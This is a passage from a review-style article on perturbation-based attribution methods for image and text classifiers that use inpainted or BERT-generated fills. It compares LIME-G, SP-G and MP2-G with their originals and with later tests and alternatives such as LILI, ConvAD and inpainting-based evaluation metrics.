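- For SP and SP-G, they used patches 5, 17, 29, 41 and 53 pixels wide, which gives five maps and ten pairs to compare.
- For LIME and LIME-G, they used five random batches of 500 perturbation samples, half the default number. They repeated this with 50 and with 150 superpixels.
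- For MP2 and MP2-G, they used masks of 28 by 28, 56 by 56 and 112 by 112 values.

They compared the maps with SSIM and two other measures. The HOG correlation compares the directions of edges, and Spearman's rank correlation compares the order in which two maps rank the pixels. Identical maps score 1 on each. In the supplement, Agarwal and Nguyen give these averages for ImageNet, with the original method first and the G-method second:

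| Methods | Setting varied | SSIM | HOG correlation | Spearman |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SP, SP-G | Patch size | 0.698, 0.781 | 0.604, 0.691 | 0.404, 0.317 |
| LIME, LIME-G (50 superpixels) | Random seed | 0.553, 0.647 | 0.848, 0.896 | 0.573, 0.667 |
| LIME, LIME-G (150 superpixels) | Random seed | 0.163, 0.371 | 0.708, 0.776 | 0.155, 0.379 |
| MP2, MP2-G | Mask size | 0.476, 0.479 | 0.453, 0.569 | 0.522, 0.698 |

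The LIME-G results are the clearest evidence for the paper's claim. LIME-G was more stable than LIME on every measure, and its advantage grew in a harder setting with 150 superpixels and only 500 samples. In that setting, LIME's maps from different seeds had little in common. The gap in SSIM between the two methods grew about 2.2 times, from 0.094 to 0.208, though the paper's text gives the increase as about three times. LIME-G's maps were still far from stable, with an SSIM of 0.371.

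SP-G was more stable than SP by two measures but less stable by Spearman's correlation. The pattern was the same on Places365, where the Spearman correlation was 0.332 for SP-G and 0.452 for SP. The paper describes the two methods as on par here, citing the high standard deviations. Those deviations, 0.261 for SP and 0.206 for SP-G on ImageNet, measure how much images differ from one another. Averaged over 1,000 images, the ImageNet gap of 0.087 is much too large to be chance. The supplement's caption for the Places365 results describes the G-methods as more robust across all metrics, but SP-G's Spearman correlation there is lower than SP's.

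One likely reason for the drop in Spearman's correlation is that SP-G assigns values close to zero over much of the image. The correlation gives the ranking of those pixels as much weight as the ranking of the important ones, so tiny differences in the background can lower it. If this is the reason, the drop matters little to someone who looks only at the bright parts of the map.

MP2-G does substantially better than MP2 on two measures but only negligibly better in SSIM, at 0.479 against 0.476. This comparison also depends on the new search. In 2019, using the original MP, Agarwal and Nguyen found that the inpainter lowered SSIM across random starting masks from 0.673 to 0.356.

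The SP and LIME figures are identical to those in the 2019 version, for which Agarwal and Nguyen chose test images from a set that excluded any image in which an object detector found more than one object. They expected the results to hold for the rest of ImageNet, but the published numbers seem to come from simpler images than a random sample would contain.

### Why inpainted samples give different maps

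Agarwal and Nguyen then examined the perturbation samples to explain these results. For SP, they slid a 53-pixel patch across a photograph of a nail. With a gray patch, the score began to fall while the patch was still far from the nail. With an inpainted patch, the score stayed fairly steady until the patch covered the nail. Across 1,000 ImageNet images, patches outside the object's bounding box changed the score by an average of 0.09 when gray and 0.04 when inpainted.

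This explains why SP tends to draw a large blob around an object and why SP-G locates objects better, but it doesn't show which map is more faithful. Part of the 0.09 may be a reaction to the gray square, but part may be a correct response to losing background that the classifier uses. An inpainter can hide that second part, as in the example of the husky in the snow, and this would improve the localization score.

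For LIME, Agarwal and Nguyen collected the top label for 100,000 perturbation samples, 500 from each of 200 images. The classifier assigned about 20.5 percent of the gray samples to three of its 1,000 classes, which were jigsaw puzzle, maze and hen-of-the-woods (a mushroom). The labels for inpainted samples were spread almost evenly. This fits the hypothesis that the classifier responds to the gray pattern. However, the 20.5 percent is not an estimate for ImageNet as a whole because, as they note, the 200 images were the 100 on which LIME-G's stability most exceeded LIME's and the 100 on which it fell furthest behind.

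Agarwal and Nguyen argue that gray samples often score near zero whichever superpixels are missing, so the linear model has almost nothing to learn from and its output changes with the seed. In one example, a photograph of a kuvasz (a white dog), the classifier labeled four of five gray samples "paper towel", and the maps from different seeds looked random. The inpainted versions of the same samples often kept a high score unless the dog's eye was missing, and LIME-G highlighted the eye each time.

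The same reasoning explains where LIME-G fails. It was more stable than LIME mostly on scenes, close-ups and tiny objects, and less stable mostly on birds and medium-sized objects. In the failures that Agarwal and Nguyen examined, the classifier still gave the inpainted samples a high score whichever superpixels were removed, so the linear model again had little to learn from. They attribute the pattern to what DeepFill-v1 can paint well, and suggest using an inpainter conditioned on the class to generate. Another possibility is that enough of a medium-sized bird remains visible after random masking for the classifier to recognize it or the inpainter to complete it.

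A further analysis in the 2019 version supports this account. Agarwal and Nguyen found that the stability of the maps correlated strongly with how widely the scores of the perturbation samples varied, both for the 100 images where LIME-G did best against LIME and for the 100 where it did worst. This suggests that a realistic fill stabilizes LIME when it makes the scores vary more from sample to sample, and that on some images a gray fill makes them vary more than a realistic one does.

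## Later tests, objections and uses

In July 2026, Lindl and colleagues published the most direct test of Agarwal and Nguyen's claims. They compared LIME and LIME-G with their own variant, LILI, on ImageNet photographs classified by Inception-v3. LILI uses LaMa, a more recent inpainter that can draw on the whole image at once and fills large holes better.

### A re-test of LIME-G

Agarwal and Nguyen had judged the realism of their samples by eye. Lindl and colleagues measured it with the Fréchet inception distance (FID). This runs two sets of images through Inception-v3, summarizes the activations near the network's output by their averages and spread, and calculates how far apart the two summaries are. They compared 10,000 real photographs with 50,000 perturbation samples, five per photograph. They also timed each method and tested its maps on 100 images:

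| Method | Fill | FID (lower is better) | Saliency metric (lower is better) | Agreement between runs (higher is better) | Seconds per map |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | Mean color of each superpixel | 30.5 | −1.625 | 0.889 | 4.4 |
| LIME-G | DeepFill | 56.5 | −1.637 | 0.723 | 8.7 |
| LILI | LaMa | 6.7 | −1.766 | 0.852 | 12.1 |

LIME-G's samples were further from real photographs than LIME's, which have patches of flat color. This undercuts the main reason for using DeepFill in LIME, which was to keep the samples close to the training images. The result is less surprising given that LIME's scattered masks look little like the single rectangles DeepFill-v1 was trained to fill.

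An untouched photograph would have the best FID, so a low FID doesn't mean that a fill removed anything. Replacing a superpixel of blue sky with its mean color barely changes it, which lowers LIME's FID. LaMa's FID may be low partly because it sometimes redraws what was there.

LIME and LIME-G were practically tied on the saliency metric. They differed by only 0.012, while the middle half of the scores across images spans more than a full point. The 2020 experiments had also found a near tie on this metric. The new scores are much lower because Lindl and colleagues used the best of 20 thresholds for each image. LILI did best, at −1.816, but this was the best of four settings on only 100 images, and Lindl and colleagues report no significance test.

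Lindl and colleagues found LIME-G much less stable than LIME, whereas in 2020 it had been more stable on every measure. They made ten maps of each image with different random samples and measured how well the rankings of the ten most important superpixels agreed, from 0 (no agreement) to 1 (identical rankings).

### Why the stability results conflict

The two tests differed in several ways:

| | 2020 | 2026 |
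|---|---|---|
| LIME's fill | The same gray everywhere | Mean color of each superpixel |
| Superpixels | SLIC algorithm, 50 or 150 per image | Quickshift algorithm, default settings |
| Samples per map | 500 | 1,000 |
| Inpainter | Original DeepFill-v1 | A reimplementation of DeepFill |
| Masks for the inpainter | Exact superpixels | Superpixels widened by 5 pixels |
| Classifier | ResNet-50 | Inception-v3 |
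| Comparison | Whole maps | Ranking of ten superpixels |

Lindl and colleagues offer two reasons for LIME's greater stability. LIME always replaces a given superpixel with the same color, while an inpainter's fill depends on which other superpixels are missing. Widening the masks also makes neighboring superpixels overlap, so removing one also removes part of the next.

Neither reason fully explains the conflict. Gray is as predictable as mean color, yet LIME with gray was less stable than LIME-G in 2020. LILI's masks were as wide as LIME-G's, and its maps were almost as stable as LIME's.

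The change from gray to mean color probably explains much of the difference in results. Agarwal and Nguyen had blamed LIME's instability on gray samples that scored near zero. Mean colors keep a crude version of the picture, so the linear model may have more variation in scores to fit. The reimplemented inpainter could also have made LIME-G worse. Neither study included both gray and mean color in its stability test, so the size of each effect is unknown.

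Lindl and colleagues also found a problem that affects good inpainters more than poor ones. Quickshift often draws a superpixel's boundary slightly inside the object, so masking the superpixel leaves a thin rim of the object visible. In a photograph of three rose hips, LaMa used these remnants to paint the rose hips back, and the classifier's confidence stayed high. Widening the mask by 8 pixels hid the remnants, and LaMa filled the gap with background. Wider masks didn't consistently improve the maps, though. LILI's average saliency score was best with 3 pixels of widening, and worse with 8 than with none.

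In one photograph, chosen to illustrate the method, LILI led LIME to rank a band-aid as the most important superpixel, while none of eight simpler fills based on flat colors did. A flat patch can match the band-aid's color, and its outline can still reveal the shape.

### The same idea applied to text

Nguyen co-authored *Double Trouble* (Pham, Bui and colleagues, 2021), which tested the idea again on text classifiers. The simplest attribution method for text deletes one word and records how far the classifier's score falls. Input marginalization instead replaces the word with candidates from BERT, a language model that predicts missing words, and averages the classifier's scores over them, weighted by BERT's probabilities. Zintgraf and colleagues had used the same average for image patches.

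Pham and colleagues used a test called ROAR ("remove and retrain"). It deletes the highest-scored words from every training and test example, retrains the classifier and measures its accuracy. A larger fall in accuracy means the map gave high scores to more of the useful words. Because the classifier is retrained on sentences with missing words, such sentences are no longer out-of-distribution.

On film reviews, replacing a word using BERT gave no advantage over deleting it. With the top 10 percent of words removed, accuracy fell to 74.6 percent using the deletion maps and 76.2 percent using the BERT maps, a small but statistically significant difference in favor of deletion. Five other comparisons, with more words removed or with BERT filling the gaps, showed no significant difference. On all three datasets, the deletion maps also better matched the words people had marked as important.

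The result was different for LIME, which removes about half of the words at once. Pham and colleagues filled these gaps with BERT's top suggestions, and the resulting maps did better than ordinary LIME's in all nine ROAR comparisons, by 0.1 to 6.6 percentage points. However, they matched people's annotations slightly less well.

The likely reason is that the two methods do different amounts of damage. Deleting one word lowered the classifiers' accuracy by only 1 to 5 points, while LIME's deletions lowered it by 16 to 26 points, so a realistic fill can repair much more after LIME's deletions. This favors LIME-G over SP-G, but the parallel between text and images is imperfect, because deleting a word only shortens the sentence, while even a small gray square adds edges and a shape that were not in the photograph.

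### Features that are easy to predict

Pham and colleagues also identified a more basic flaw. In the phrase "hot air balloons", BERT can predict any of the three words from the other two and the rest of the text. Suppose it gives the original word a probability of q, and the classifier's average score with the alternatives is s̄. The attribution is then

s(x) − [q · s(x) + (1 − q) · s̄] = (1 − q)(s(x) − s̄)

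Scores lie between 0 and 1, so the attribution can't exceed 1 − q. BERT gave "hot" a probability of 0.9997, which limits its attribution to 0.0003 however much the classifier depends on it. (Input marginalization reports log-odds, which don't have this exact limit but also shrink to zero as q approaches 1.)

BERT's top suggestion was the original word between 49 and 65 percent of the time, depending on the dataset, and in those cases BERT gave it an average probability above 0.8. When Pham and colleagues gave the classifier's last layer random weights, which should change the map, the attributions of "hot", "air" and "balloons" stayed near zero all three times.

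The objection also applies to images whenever the inpainter restores the feature that the classifier uses. DeepFill-v1 supplies one fill instead of an average, so there is no smooth limit like 1 − q. But when that fill restores the feature, the score hardly changes, and the region gets an attribution near zero whether the classifier relies on the feature or ignores it.

Of the three G-methods, SP-G is the most vulnerable to the inpainter restoring the object, because its small square leaves most of a large object visible, as with the freight car that the inpainter completed. LIME-G hides much more, although thin remnants can still reveal the object.

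MP2-G has some protection against the inpainter restoring what was removed, because it keeps removing pixels until the score collapses. If the inpainter restores a wheel from the rest of the train, the search can go on to remove the rest of the train. A snowy background is harder to remove, since an inpainter may be able to restore it from any corner that remains.

A predictable region can get a low score even if the classifier relies on it. This is a flaw if the map is meant to show which regions the classifier relies on, but the score correctly shows that the classifier would lose little information if the region were hidden.

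### Metrics that favor a particular fill

In its developers' own tests, input marginalization had done better than replacing a word with a neutral placeholder, but they had not tested plain deletion. Pham and colleagues traced this advantage to the metric, which removed the highest-scored words by replacing them with BERT's suggestions, just as the method did. They added plain deletion to the comparison and ran the test both ways, with lower scores being better:

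| How the metric removes words | BERT maps, film reviews | Deletion maps, film reviews | BERT maps, sentence pairs | Deletion maps, sentence pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deletes them | 0.473 | 0.424 | 0.391 | 0.251 |
| Replaces them using BERT | 0.492 | 0.507 | 0.282 | 0.333 |

On both datasets, each method won when the metric removed words in the same way as the method did.

This makes one of the 2020 results more impressive. SP-G and LIME-G outperformed SP and LIME on the deletion metric, even though the metric replaced pixels with gray, the fill that SP and LIME use, so any bias of this kind should have favored SP and LIME. Agarwal and colleagues pointed out other problems with the metric in the 2019 version of the paper. It treats pixels as independent of one another, and the score may fall just because the image has become unnatural.

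The choice of fill can also change which method ranks best. Picard and colleagues scored more than 15 attribution methods on more than 2,000 ImageNet images and found that the deletion metric's ranking depended heavily on the fill. They showed that the fill can change the ranking even with a linear model, whose score is a weighted sum of pixel values. Setting pixel i to zero lowers the score by xᵢwᵢ, its value times its weight, so the best map ranks pixels by that product. Adding random noise between 0 and 1 changes the score by an average of ½wᵢ, so the best map ranks pixels by weight alone.

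(Their proof for noise puts the highest weights first. Adding positive noise to those pixels raises the score, so a metric that rewards low scores would favor the opposite order. The best ranking still depends on the fill.)

Using an inpainter in the metric doesn't solve this. Picard and colleagues give an example in which one map selected scattered random pixels and another selected a structured region. A diffusion model, a newer kind of image generator, filled both gaps and produced nearly the same picture, so the two maps would get nearly the same score. The same can happen inside LIME-G. If different masks lead to the same picture, the classifier's scores can't show which superpixels mattered.

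They recommend a fill that depends on the classifier but not on the photograph, almost the reverse of inpainting. They adjust an image until the activations just before the network's final layer are as close to zero as possible, then use that image to fill gaps in every photograph. In their tests, this fill balanced removing information with staying close to the training images better than existing fills did. They developed it for scoring attribution maps but suggest it could also help methods such as LIME.

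### A second black box

Chanchal, Kelly and Chockler (2025) object in *Activation-Deactivation* that generative fills introduce "yet another black-box model", the inpainting network. If a map looks wrong, the fault may lie with the classifier or with the inpainter. In the comparison between LIME-G and LILI, agreement between runs rose from 0.723 to 0.852 with a different inpainter and the same classifier, so this is a practical concern.

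Their alternative, ConvAD, passes a mask through a convolutional network along with the image instead of filling in the masked pixels. At each layer, it computes the fraction of each activation's inputs that comes from visible pixels, and at chosen points it sets an activation to zero if that fraction is too low. When nothing is masked, the network gives exactly its usual output.

Chanchal and colleagues tested this on three networks and three datasets, using 150 images from each dataset. For each image, they looked for a minimal set of pixels sufficient to keep the classification. They then pasted those pixels onto 100 other backgrounds and counted how often the classification stayed the same. ConvAD's pixel sets were 30 to 40 percent more robust on average than those from the other methods. But on backgrounds taken from real photographs, the classification stayed the same only about 20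 percent of the time, even when they required the pixels to keep at least 90 percent of the original confidence.

They compared ConvAD with constant fills and with an earlier method for masking inside the network, but not with an inpainter, so the results don't show whether ConvAD or inpainting is better. ConvAD also needs access to the network's internals and works only on convolutional networks, while SP-G and LIME-G need only the classifier's output. It has difficulty with scattered masks too, because many activations then combine visible and hidden pixels, which it cannot separate.

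### Using an inpainter to score maps

Cohen, Chefer and Wolf (2025), in *A Meaningful Perturbation Metric for Evaluating Explainability Methods*, cite Agarwal and Nguyen's paper but use inpainting to evaluate finished maps. One advantage is cost, since they need about ten inpainter runs per map instead of the hundreds that making a map can take. Their inpainter is Stable Diffusion, which follows a text prompt. The test works as follows:

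1. Find the class that the classifier ranks second for the image.
2. Mask the patches that the map scores highest, starting with 10 percent of the image and going up to 50 percent.
3. Have Stable Diffusion fill the gap, using the name of the second-ranked class as the prompt.
4. Count a success if that class becomes the classifier's top prediction.
5. Make a new map for that class, and give the success more weight if the important pixels lie in the repainted area or in areas that already supported the class.

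The metric requires the model's prediction to change to one particular class, which excludes cases where the model classifies a damaged image as a "jigsaw puzzle". Cohen and colleagues rescaled all scores to between 0 and 1 and tested whether the metric could tell real attribution methods from random maps. On ResNet-50, the average gap between the two was 0.49, against 0.43 for the best conventional metric. On two other convolutional networks, the gaps were 0.55 against 0.42 and 0.69 against 0.32. On a vision transformer, a type of network that processes images as patches, the metric did about as well as blurring.

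Random maps may be too easy a comparison. They select scattered patches, which leave Stable Diffusion little room to paint a new object, whereas many real maps select a compact region. A box in the center of the image would be a harder test. The metric also works only for classes that Stable Diffusion can draw, which left 661 of ImageNet's 1,000 for ResNet-50. If Pham and colleagues' finding applies here, an inpainting metric would favor the G-methods, which Cohen and colleagues did not test.

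They also showed 22 people pairs of maps that their new metric and a conventional one ranked differently. The participants overwhelmingly preferred the map that the new metric ranked higher. This shows that the maps looked convincing, but it doesn't show that they were correct or useful.

Giang Nguyen, Daeyoung Kim and Anh Nguyen had examined usefulness more directly in a 2021 study, *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods and its correlation with automatic evaluation scores*. Attribution maps helped people with image classification no more than similar training images did. People working with the maps were worse at telling dog breeds apart than the classifier alone. The maps' scores on automatic metrics also poorly predicted how well people performed with them. The study did not include the G-methods, but it weakens any inference that they help users more because they score better.

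### Checking a seal detector

Inpainting can also answer specific questions about a model without producing a heatmap. Aghakishiyeva, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Photorealistic Inpainting for Perturbation-based Explanations in Ecological Monitoring*, studied a network that finds harbor seals in drone photographs of Glacier Bay, Alaska. They outlined the seals in 44 test images and used Stable Diffusion to make three kinds of edit:

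- **Removing the seals.** With ice or water in place of the seals, the detector found nothing in 36 of the 44 images.
- **Replacing the seals with boats.** Stable Diffusion produced a believable boat in only 20 images, and the detector still reported a seal in ten of them.
- **Changing the background.** They pasted the seals into 15 new settings, for a total of 660 images. The detector missed the seals in only 42 of these, most often on beaches.

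The removals suggest that the detector responds to the seals themselves, and the new backgrounds support this. The new backgrounds also avoid the problem of the husky in the snow, because the researchers chose a different setting instead of letting the inpainter restore the old one. The results with boats point to a specific weakness, and the researchers suggest collecting more such images for training.

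The edits have their own uncertainties, since one boat could go undetected while a similar-looking one was detected with a confidence of 0.45. The researchers didn't compare inpainting with gray or blurred fills, so the study doesn't show how much the realism contributed. Because the method takes a lot of computing, they recommend it for validating models and investigating failures, not for routine use on every image.
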